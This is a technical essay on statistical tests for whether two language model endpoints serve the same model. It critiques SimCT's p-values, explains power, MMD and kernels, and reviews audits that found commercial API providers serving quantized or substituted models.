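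In the simplest such test, the null hypothesis is that the A–B scores are lower than the A–A scores by at least some margin. The t statistic is the margin minus the observed drop, divided by the standard error. The following figures are invented and assume a margin of 0.05, a standard error of 0.01 and 138 queries.

| Observed drop in mean score | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | about 9 × 10^−7 |
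| 0.03 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.06 | −1 | 0.84 |
| 0.08 | −3 | above 0.99 |

Identical models now give tiny p-values, clearly different ones give values near 1, and a drop close to the margin gives something in between, which matches the pattern in the Baichuan table. This would also explain the p-value of 0.02 for the 13B model at temperature 0.5. Applying the same formula in reverse to the printed p-values puts the identical pairs about 9.5 standard errors inside the margin for the 13B model at temperature 0.2, 6.6 for the 7B model, and 2.1 for the 13B model at temperature 0.5. A higher temperature makes the answers, and so the scores, more variable, which would increase the standard error and weaken the evidence for the same margin.

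A test of whether the A–B scores were above some fixed level, such as 0.5, would also give p-values near 0 for identical models and near 1 for very different ones. But it would ignore the reference pairs, contrary to the paper's description. The result of either test would depend on a margin or fixed level that the paper doesn't give.

The code would settle this, but although Zhao and colleagues write that they have made their code and datasets public, the paper gives no link. Someone who rebuilds SimCT from the text and follows the footnote will get a test that rejects nearly every faithful copy. Comparing a model with itself a few times would quickly reveal the problem, since only about one in 20 comparisons would pass.

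### Inconclusive results counted as detections

SimCT has only two verdicts, consistent and inconsistent. It treats p-values of 0.95 or more as real evidence of inconsistency, and values between 0.05 and 0.95 as not significant in either direction. It labels both groups inconsistent, on the grounds that wrongly passing a faulty copy causes more trouble in industry than wrongly rejecting a good one.

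This rule is defensible for deployment, since a team may decide to hold back any copy it hasn't shown to be faithful, but it is a misleading way to measure accuracy because it counts every inconclusive result on a pair of different models as a correct detection. Two of the six comparisons between different configurations in the Baichuan table, the temperature comparisons, are examples. Their values of 0.79 and 0.82 don't meet the paper's own standard for evidence of a difference, and the paper calls the first not very informative, yet the rule scores both as successes. The paper doesn't report how many of SimCT's correct verdicts on the 15 inconsistent pairs came about this way.

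SimCT's success on the consistent pairs is evidence that its scores carry information, because an inconclusive result counts as a mistake there. Its results on the 15 inconsistent pairs are much weaker evidence that it can detect a difference, because a test that ignored the answers and always returned 0.5 would be right on all of them.

SimCT's web demo also converts the p-value into a confidence level, although a p-value is not the probability that either verdict is right. The demo displays 1 minus p for a verdict of "consistent" and p for "inconsistent". The temperature comparison, with p = 0.79, would appear as "inconsistent" with 79% confidence, and a comparison with p = 0.06 would appear as "inconsistent" with 6% confidence.

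A third verdict, "undecided", avoids these problems. A consistency test could return "consistent" or "inconsistent" only when it has evidence for that verdict, and "undecided" otherwise. Li and Ni similarly name a winner only where the evidence is strong enough. They declined to name one for 33 of their 270 pairs, and they state that declining is not evidence of a tie.

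## What does a p-value show when the models were trained differently?

When two models were trained differently, the null hypothesis that their output distributions are identical is almost always false. A small p-value therefore mainly shows that the tester collected enough answers to detect the difference.

For identical models, the t statistic varies around zero. If the mean scores differ, it varies around

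√N × gap / s

where the gap is the true difference between the mean A–A and A–B scores, s is the standard deviation of the per-query differences, and N is the number of queries. A larger gap or more queries moves t away from zero, so the p-values pile up near zero. The table shows where they fall with SimCT's 138 queries, using a normal approximation.

| True gap, in standard deviations | p below 0.01 | p below 0.05 | p above 0.5 |
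|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 22% | 28% |
| 0.24 | 60% | 80% | 2% |
| 0.5 | over 99% | over 99% | almost never |

With a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, a p-value above 0.5 is more likely than one below 0.05, even though the models differ. If two different models have equal mean scores, the top row applies no matter how many queries the tester sends.

A small p-value also doesn't identify training as the cause. A different temperature or system prompt can open the same gap.

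### How many queries a test needs

To have 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, t must pass 1.96 in 80% of runs. A normally distributed quantity is above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so t has to be centred on 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Setting the expression above equal to 2.80 and solving for N gives

N = 7.85 × (s / gap)²

| Gap, in standard deviations | Queries for 80% power |
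|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.24 | 137 |
| 0.1 | 785 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 |
| 0.01 | about 78,500 |

SimCT's 138 queries are therefore enough to detect a gap of about 0.24 standard deviations 80% of the time. If the standard deviation s is 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale, that gap is 0.024 points. The test detects a gap of 0.1 standard deviations only about 22% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require 785 queries, which means 2,355 answers instead of 414.

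The rule is a simple case of a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which set out standard statistical methods for language model evaluations. In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. The example assumes evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which makes the variance of the differences 1/12, but the paper uses 1/9. With the correct variance, the formula gives about 727 questions. Kübler and colleagues find the same dependence on the gap, the noise and √N for answers marked right or wrong.

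The tester needs to estimate s before the test, and can do so from a pilot run or by comparing the model with itself. The self-comparison can give too low a value, because s is often larger when the models differ. Some evaluators already plan this way. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), for example, uses a power analysis to justify its 30 runs per configuration.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With 138 queries, an observed gap has to be at least 0.17 standard deviations to give a p-value below 0.05. If the true gap is 0.1, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by about two-thirds or more.

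### A p-value is not a distance

Suppose two teams each compare a copy with its original, and s is 0.10 in both cases. The first team finds a gap of 0.05 standard deviations over 10,000 queries, and the second finds a gap of 0.5 standard deviations over 20 queries.

| Queries | Mean gap in score | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 6 × 10^−7 | 0.003 to 0.007 |
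| 20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.003 to 0.097 |

The first p-value is more than 60,000 times smaller than the second, even though the first gap is ten times smaller. Ranking the two copies by p-value would put them in the wrong order.

An effect size alone would also mislead, so the teams need its interval as well. The second team's best estimate is 0.05, but its interval extends down to 0.003, so the true gap could be smaller than the first team's. If a gap below 0.01 doesn't matter in practice, the first copy is fine despite its tiny p-value, and the second team needs more data.

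Arawjo (2026) takes the same position in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Arawjo's software, evalstats, prioritizes intervals and effect sizes over p-values and paired comparisons over unpaired ones, and it reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. For evaluations with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, because simulations showed they are often badly calibrated at that size.

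Arawjo also warns against running tests on raw scores from a language model judge, such as the GPT-4o scorer in the SimCT experiments. A judge's bias cancels when the two models are identical, but it may not when they were trained differently. If the judge gives higher scores to long answers and B writes longer answers than A, the test can return a very small p-value. That is good evidence that the models differ, but not that B's answers are better.

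### Variation between queries and between answers

The per-query differences vary for two reasons. The true gap is larger on some queries than on others, since two models may agree about the capital of France but disagree about a minor poet. The score on any one query also changes each time the models answer it.

Suppose the tester collects K independent sets of three answers to each query and averages the K differences. The variance of the overall mean gap is then

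(V_query + V_answer / K) / N

where V_query is the variance of the true gap from query to query, and V_answer is the average variance from answering the same query again. More answers per query shrink only the second term. More queries shrink both.

The next table shows the gap that a test detects 80% of the time. It uses invented values of 0.004 for V_query and 0.006 for V_answer, which give s = 0.10 when K is 1.

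| Sets of answers per query | Detectable gap with 138 queries | Detectable gap with each set on a new query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Unlimited | 0.015 | 0 |

Collecting more repeated answers can't bring the first column below 0.015 if the tester wants to draw conclusions about queries they didn't send. If the tester cares only about these 138 queries, the differences between them aren't sampling error, and enough repeats can make the result as precise as the tester likes. The limit also doesn't apply if the models are identical, because the true gap is then zero on every query, so V_query is zero and a repeat reduces the error as much as a new query.

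How much repetition helps depends on what the evaluator measures. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, at temperature 0.3 for most of them. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which counts the brands that models recommend, found a similar pattern. Three models answered 250 questions five times each. Differences between combinations of model and question accounted for 83.8% of the variance, and differences between repeated answers accounted for only 16.2%.

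*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using over 100,000 pairs of models. Variation between answers to the same question was usually the larger part of the noise, so averaging several answers helped a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models need to differ by about 11 percentage points to reach p = 0.05 in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing by problem or averaging many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

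These findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to the score of a single model, which depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Wang looked at differences between two models on the same questions. Taking the difference cancels most of the effect of difficulty, so variation between answers makes up more of the remaining variation. The balance also depends on temperature. On one benchmark, Wang found more variation between questions than between answers at temperature 0.2, and the reverse at 0.8. SimCT also works with differences, so its case is probably closer to Wang's, although Wang's data cover only correctness scores.

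Lowering the temperature to remove variation between answers doesn't solve the problem. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Greedy decoding removes the variation between answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question stays at 1/4, and asking each question repeatedly can no longer reduce it. The test would also compare the models at a setting that users may never choose.

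For a fixed number of answers, new queries always do at least as well as repeats in the formula above. Repeats can still be worthwhile if new queries are expensive to write and check. On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, repeats become worthwhile once a new problem costs about as much as 3.5 answers.

Google research on evaluations with human raters gives another reason to collect repeats. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* found that the variation among responses to the same item helps in estimating p-values. A follow-up, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that, with a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer responses on more items. The formula applies only to a simple average of per-query differences, so it does not rule out this result. A metric that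 uses the spread of responses to each item needs several responses to estimate that spread, which may explain the finding. The estimates also depend on a simulator. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), earlier work of this kind assumed particular distributions for the responses and treated them as independent across items.

### Repeated answers are not new queries

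With 138 queries and 20 sets of answers to each, a tester has 2,760 differences. Entering them all in a t-test as if they came from 2,760 queries makes the p-value too small. The standard error comes out too small by a factor of

√(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between queries, V_query / (V_query + V_answer). With the invented values above, ρ is 0.4 and the factor is 2.9. If the true mean gap over all possible queries were zero, this test would report a significant difference about half the time instead of 5% of the time. More repeats would make it worse.

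When Zhou and colleagues pooled all five runs on their programming problems, the confidence intervals were about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new problems. With correct intervals, they couldn't distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) deliberately demonstrates the same problem with a different kind of model. It has 90 pairs of scores, roughly ten times the number of independent observations. The differences are significant when the test counts every pair, but not when it counts only the independent observations.

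The simplest remedy is to average the repeats for each query and run the t-test on the 138 averages. Queries can also be related, for instance when several are about the same passage. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

Using the same answer in several pairs causes a similar error, even when the models are identical. Five answers from A and five from B make 10 A–A pairs and 25 A–B pairs, but all 35 scores come from only ten answers. One odd answer from A changes four of the A–A scores and five of the A–B scores. A t-test that treats the 35 scores as independent will produce too many false positives.

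### Eight models compared with GPT-4

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) avoids this error by shuffling the answers instead of the scores. Its method can test a change of prompt or model. For two models, it works as follows.

1. Collect k answers from each model to the same prompt.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, and compute the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction) for every A–A pair and every A–B pair.
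3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. The measure, ω, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and largest when they don't overlap at all.
4. Pool the 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k many times, and recompute ω each time. The p-value then follows as in the sign-flip test, with ω in place of the mean.

The null hypothesis is that the two output distributions are equal, but the test can detect only differences that affect the similarities. This method collects many answers to one prompt, so its result doesn't measure variation between prompts. SimCT instead collects three answers to each of many queries.

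In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues compared eight models with GPT-4. The figures below are averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. They come from the paper's first version, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), and the 2025 version has the same average p-values.

| Model | ω | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.02) |
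| SmolLM-135M | 0.29 (0.04) | 0.02 (0.04) |
| GPT-2 | 0.28 (0.05) | 0.10 (0.13) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 (0.05) | 0.24 (0.25) |
| MagicPrompt | 0.23 (0.06) | 0.37 (0.35) |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.23 (0.04) | 0.28 (0.25) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.21 (0.02) | 0.50 (0.21) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.19 (0.05) | 0.67 (0.31) |

Of the eight models compared with GPT-4, only Llama-3.1 and SmolLM differed significantly from it. The other six results are false negatives, because all eight models are different from GPT-4. Some are very different, such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and MagicPrompt, a small model that writes prompts for image generators. Rauba and colleagues rightly note that the finding holds for the number of answers they used. They don't report that number for this experiment, so readers can't work out how large a difference the test could have detected.

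Very small differences also separate significant from non-significant results here. SmolLM and GPT-2 differ in ω by only 0.01, which is much less than the variation between runs. SmolLM's p-values have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so at least one of them must be above 0.05.

Testing eight models at once weakens the evidence further. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For eight tests the cut-off is 0.05 / 8, or about 0.006, and neither average p-value of 0.02 meets it. Keeping 80% power at this cut-off takes about 63% more answers than at 0.05, by the same formula as before.

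The ω values also need care, because ω is above zero even for two samples from the same model. Gemma's average p-value of 0.67 means about two-thirds of the random splits gave an ω at least as large as the real one. Its ω of 0.19 is therefore no more than chance would produce, and it doesn't measure how far Gemma is from GPT-4.

Another experiment by Rauba and colleagues suggests that the test often had low power. They changed details of a patient in a medical prompt, where some changes should alter the recommended treatment and others shouldn't. With a false positive rate of 5%, the test detected between 2% and 23% of the changes that should matter, depending on the model, according to a chart on their conference poster. They treat a low rate as a weakness of the model, which may have ignored the change, but the rate could equally be low because the test had too few answers to detect the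 model's response.

Changing the embedding model or the distance measure can also increase the test's power. In one experiment, the team told a model to act as a doctor, a comedian or one of six other characters, and tested whether its answers changed. Three of the eight instructions had a significant effect with the embedding model they used for most experiments, and all eight did with each of three other embedding models (p < 0.01). For "act as a doctor", ω was 0.21 and not significant with the original embeddings, but 0.07 and significant with one of the others (p < 0.001). In a similar comparison of distance measures, two of the eight changes were significant with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and all eight were with the energy distance. A different embedding model or distance measure might therefore have separated more of the models from GPT-4 with the same number of answers.

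## Which differences does a comparison of mean scores miss?

SimCT's t-test compares the A–B scores with the A–A scores, but never compares B's answers with each other. The two mean scores can therefore be equal even when the models give quite different answers, and B's answers can even score as more similar to A's than A's answers are to each other.

### Two models with equal mean scores

Suppose the response score is 1 when two answers match exactly and 0 when they don't, so the mean score is the probability of a match. A question has three possible answers. A gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and B with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Two answers from A match with probability

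0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375

and an answer from A matches one from B with probability

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.375

B never gives the third answer, yet the mean scores are equal, so the t-test has nothing to detect on queries like this one.

If A gives answer i with probability a_i and B gives it with probability b_i, the gap between the two mean scores is

(A–B) − (A–A) = Σ a_i (b_i − a_i)

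The gap weights each change in probability by A's probability for that answer. B moves 0.25 from the third answer to the second, but A gives those two answers equal probability, so the gain and the loss cancel. If A spreads its answers evenly over its options, the gap is zero for every B that uses only those options. This is why the evenly split yes-or-no model in the first section had the same scores as a model that always answers yes.

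Now suppose A says yes 70% of the time and B always says yes. Two answers from A match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but an answer from A matches one from B with probability 0.70, because B always gives A's most common answer. A two-sided t-test would detect this gap with enough samples. A one-sided test that checks only for a drop in similarity would instead treat the gap as extra evidence that the models are the same. The margin test that might explain SimCT's Baichuan p-values is one-sided.

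Even a two-sided test misses a difference if the gaps on different queries cancel out. If A says yes 70% of the time on each of two questions, and B says yes 80% of the time on one and 60% on the other, the A–B scores are 0.62 and 0.54. Their mean is 0.58, the same as the A–A score.

### Adding the B–B comparison

The tester can fix this by running the comparison in both directions. In the first example, B's answers match each other with probability 0.5 and match A's with probability only 0.375, so taking B as the reference reveals the difference. Adding the two drops in similarity gives

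MMD = [(A–A) − (A–B)] + [(B–B) − (A–B)] = (A–A) + (B–B) − 2 × (A–B)

This is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. For exact matches, it equals Σ (a_i − b_i)², the sum of the squared differences in probability. It is zero only when every answer has the same probability under both models, and distances on different queries can't cancel because none is negative.

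| A's probabilities | B's probabilities | A–A | A–B | B–B | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 0 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines the MMD differently, in a way that explains its name. The MMD is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a chosen class. For suitable classes, its square equals the formula above. Gao and colleagues, whose Model Equality Testing uses this distance, call the square the MMD, and the rest of this section does the same.

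SimCT's design would need only one more answer per query to include the B–B comparison. With two answers from each model, the tester can compute

score(A1, A2) + score(B1, B2) − score(A1, B2) − score(B1, A2)

for each query, and the average of these values estimates the MMD. Gretton and colleagues build one of their estimators from the same four terms. If the models are identical, swapping A2 with B2 reverses the sign, so the t-test and the sign-flip test both work as before. With 138 queries, this takes 552 answers instead of 414.

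### Getting a p-value

A tester with more answers can use every pair. Suppose each model answers the yes-or-no question ten times. A gives seven yeses and three noes, and B gives ten yeses. Of the 45 pairs within A's answers, 24 match. All the pairs within B's answers match, as do 70 of the 100 pairs between the models. The estimated MMD is 24/45 + 1 − 1.4, or about 0.133, while the true value is 0.18. The estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be too high, too low or even negative.

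To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the 20 answers between the two groups, as in Rauba and colleagues' test, and recomputes the MMD each time. The MMD reaches 0.133 only when all three noes land in the same group, which happens 21% of the time, so the p-value is 0.21. If a second question gave the same counts, and the tester shuffled each question's answers separately, the combined p-value would be 0.21², or about 0.04. A few answers to each of many prompts can together give good evidence even when no single prompt does.

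Gao and colleagues omit the two 1s that the sign-flip formula adds, so their p-values are slightly too small. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) puts the usual understatement at about one divided by the number of shuffles. For the 1,000 simulations in Gao and colleagues' main experiments, the understatement is about 0.001, which hardly matters at the 0.05 level.

### Choosing a kernel

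Long answers almost never match exactly, so the tester needs a score that gives credit for partial similarity. The score must be a kernel for the MMD to remain a distance. A kernel scores two answers by turning each into a list of numbers, called features, multiplying the lists entry by entry, and adding up the products. The MMD is the squared distance between the two models' average features. Exact match is a kernel with one feature for every possible answer, so each model's average features are its answer probabilities. The score from a trained classifier such as SimCT's is not guaranteed to be a kernel, so it might still miss some differences even with the B–B term.

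The features determine which differences the test can detect. If the only feature is whether the answer is correct, the MMD on a prompt is the squared difference between the models' accuracies, and the test can't distinguish two models that are right equally often. Gretton and colleagues mention a kernel for numerical data that can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance.

A universal kernel misses no difference between two distributions, because its MMD is zero only when they are equal. Exact match is universal for answers of limited length. So is the all-substrings kernel, which counts every stretch of text that two answers share but is slow to compute. Exact match, however, needs many samples. If no two answers in the data are identical, all three terms are zero, so the estimated MMD is zero however different the models are.

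Gretton and colleagues write that the class of functions must be "rich enough" to detect any difference but "restrictive" enough for the estimate to converge quickly. No kernel removes this trade-off completely. Even a test that would detect every difference with enough samples has no guaranteed power at a fixed sample size, unless the tester assumes something about the distributions.

Gao and colleagues chose a kernel that isn't universal. Their Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

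k(y, y′) = number of positions i where y_i = y′_i

The Hamming MMD effectively compares how often each token occurs at each position, but not which tokens occur together. Suppose model A answers "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, and model B answers "New Angeles" or "Los York" with equal probability. Two answers from A match at both positions half the time and at neither position the other half, so they share one token on average. The same is true of B. An answer from A and an answer from B always share exactly one token. The Hamming MMD is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, although the two models never give the same answer. With exact match, the MMD would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.

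Real changes to a language model usually alter the token frequencies at one or more positions, and the Hamming kernel needs far fewer samples than exact match. In one comparison with ten answers per prompt, the Hamming kernel detected a 4-bit copy of a model 93% of the time, while exact match detected it 5% of the time. A kernel based on the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other detected the 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, only 15% of the time.

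### What Model Equality Testing could detect

Gao and colleagues released their results in October 2024 and published them at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The models they tested are now old, but their experiments remain one of the most complete measurements of what this kind of test can detect.

They used 25 prompts at a time, each asking for a continuation of a 100-character passage from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. They sampled continuations of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They compared the original weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, with four altered versions. Three were quantized, meaning they stored or computed with the numbers at lower precision (16, 8 or 4 bits). The fourth added a watermark, which slightly shifts the choice of tokens so that the text can later be recognized as machine-written. For each comparison, they ran the test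 100 times on each of ten sets of prompts.

With an average of ten answers per prompt from each side (250 per side in total), the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at the 0.05 level, but its power varied widely between models. The next table shows how often the test rejected sameness at this sample size.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | Original against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
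| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% | 6% |

The last column is close to the 5% that a valid test should give. For Gemma-2, the test flagged the 8-bit copy no more often than it flagged an unchanged copy.

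The test was much weaker against 16-bit copies, where the effect of kernel choice was reversed. With more samples, the other tests reached full power, while the Hamming test improved only slowly. Gao and colleagues suggest that the 16-bit and 32-bit versions differ in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, was easier to detect. Llama-3 8B was trained on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate and tested after each pass through the data. After one pass, which took only 42 training steps, the test had more than 50% power. This held even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so fine-tuning on one subject had changed the model's answers on another. The test also detected large changes in temperature, distinguishing 1 from 0.5 and 1.5 at least 97% of the time.

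Different models split text into different tokens, so to compare them the team counted matching characters instead, which reduces the test's power. For Llama-3 8B, detection of the 8-bit copy fell from 79% to 30%, though using 50 answers per prompt raised it to 96%. Across 13 models, including five from OpenAI, the test still detected every swap of one model for another 100% of the time, except swaps between two Llama models. With Llama-3.1 8B as the reference, it detected Llama-3 8B 76% of the time and Llama-3.1 70B 75% of the time. With Llama-3.1 70B as the reference, it detected Llama-3.1 8B only 53% of the time. The detection rate depends on which model is the reference, even though the distance between the two is the same, because the cut-off for significance comes from simulated comparisons of the reference with itself, and some models vary more than others.

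The MMD also measures how far apart two models are, which a p-value can't do. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family were usually closer together than models of the same size. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were an exception, and were farther apart than the generations of Llama were from each other.

### The 2024 audit of 31 endpoints

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers, who claimed that each endpoint served one of four Llama models. They tested the two 8B models on Wikipedia prompts, coding problems from HumanEval and chat requests from UltraChat, and the two 70B models on the Wikipedia prompts only. Each audit on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

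An honest provider might run a model at 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so the team accepted both. They compared each endpoint with each version and rejected only if both p-values were below the cut-off. If an endpoint matches the 32-bit version, for example, that comparison gives a p-value below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, and requiring a second rejection cannot raise the false alarm rate. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected.

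They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two of Groq's four and one of Fireworks' four. The cut-off was a 50% failure rate, and some of these verdicts are more secure than others. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test on every sample. Amazon's Llama-3 70B failed 58% of the time in the results used for the final count, but 32% of the time in another of the paper's tables.

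The 20 passes are weaker evidence than the 11 failures. Requiring two rejections reduces power, and so does comparing characters. Under the audit's rules, the test detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B 0% of the time and an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B 12% of the time, compared with 92% or more for the two 70B models. An 8B endpoint that passed could easily have been running at 8 bits. Together, one of only two providers that disclosed changes affecting the output distribution, said it used quantization and passed on all four models. (Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

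Some of the deviations were as large as those from switching to a different model. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was at a distance of 0.03 from the original weights, about as far from them as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers also seemed less varied. Its three continuations of one passage about a book of interviews all named the same publisher, city and year, while the original model's continuations varied in these details. A test that compares only A–A and A–B scores is least able to detect this kind of change, because B may be giving A's more likely answers more often.

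### What a rejection leaves unknown

A rejection is evidence that the distributions differ, but it doesn't show whether the endpoint is worse. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD with the difference in HumanEval accuracy and found that the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps (R² = 0.392). The accuracies of the six flagged 8B endpoints show how weak this relationship is.

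| Endpoint | Accuracy | Original 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Llama-3 8B | 19% | 17% |
| Fireworks, Llama-3.1 8B | 68% | 67% |
| Amazon, Llama-3.1 8B | 52% | 67% |
| Groq, Llama-3.1 8B | 26% | 67% |
| Perplexity, Llama-3.1 8B | 6% | 67% |
| Perplexity, Llama-3 8B | 0% | 17% |

Two of the six lost no accuracy. Amazon's Llama-3.1 8B scored 15 points below the 32-bit weights but 13 points above the 16-bit weights, which the audit also accepted as genuine. The 16-bit weights scored only 39%, a surprisingly large 28 points below the 32-bit weights. These scores come from only 20 coding problems, so they are weak evidence about other tasks.

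The MMD can also be large when the accuracies are equal, because two models can give different wrong answers. Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B and a 4-bit copy of the same model both solved almost none of the problems, but Perplexity's version wrote incorrect code, while the 4-bit copy produced strings of exclamation marks.

The cause of a rejection is just as uncertain, because a change of settings can trigger one even when the model stays the same. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* measured how often this happens with a test that asks five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number or colour, 50 times each and compares how often the model chooses each option. The experiments applied up to 26 changes to each of four current models. When the prompt told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lower case or in JSON, a data format, for example, the test rejected at least 99% of the time.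 Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, and minor changes such as a neutral system prompt led to rejection at most 31% of the time.

### What later audits have found

Multiple-choice questions avoid the kernel problem because they have only a few possible answers. Matches are common, so a test can compare whole distributions without a carefully chosen kernel. The relay test did this for 16 models on sale in September 2026 and tried all 240 substitutions of one for another. Comparing a model with itself gave average p-values of about 0.5 to 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected when p-values are uniform. Most substitutions gave average p-values between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the hardest one to detect averaged about 0.005. For the four models with published costs, a 250-request audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents once the tester had collected reference answers.

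Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used one-word answers to survey 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. For 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, he compared the distance between their answer distributions with the distances between different models. Ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. That threshold is well below the typical distance between different models, but some pairs far exceeded it. Two providers of Llama 3.2 3B were 0.716 apart, while the median for different models was 0.463. Conversely, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an openly available Qwen model as a model usually is to itself. Bruckner presents these as differences between distributions, not as accusations of fraud, and notes that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching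 could explain a deviation.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested eight models from each of three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the official service isn't available. A fingerprinting tool, which guesses the model from its answers to chosen questions, identified a different model from the one advertised at 11 of the 24 endpoints. The team also ran Model Equality Testing, and the results depended on the prompts. The test rejected 11 endpoints on a set of competition mathematics problems and 16 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

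A test that passes an endpoint on one set of prompts can miss a large drop in accuracy on another, whichever kernel it uses. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test on the mathematics problems, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam where the official model scored 83.82%.

Comparing accuracies would have had the same problem. The fingerprinting tool matched one reseller's GPT-4o mini to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The real versions of these two models score 44.61% and 42.93% on the science questions, but 14.44% and 3.33% on the mathematics problems.

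Zhang and colleagues also checked Model Equality Testing on six endpoints they had set up, three honest and three with substituted models. The test wrongly rejected the honest endpoints 4.67% of the time and missed the substitutions 18.67% of the time. When GLM-4-9B, a small open model, replaced GPT-5, the test missed the swap 18% of the time. Gao and colleagues had detected 100% of swaps between families, so this result suggests that their figure doesn't hold for every set of prompts and sample size.

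A provider can also use the substitute for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and distinguishes it from full substitution. If a cheaper model answers a share ρ of the requests, every difference in probability is multiplied by ρ. The MMD adds up squared differences, so it is multiplied by ρ². If the provider diverts 10% of requests, the MMD is 1% of its value under full substitution, and a test needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the difference.

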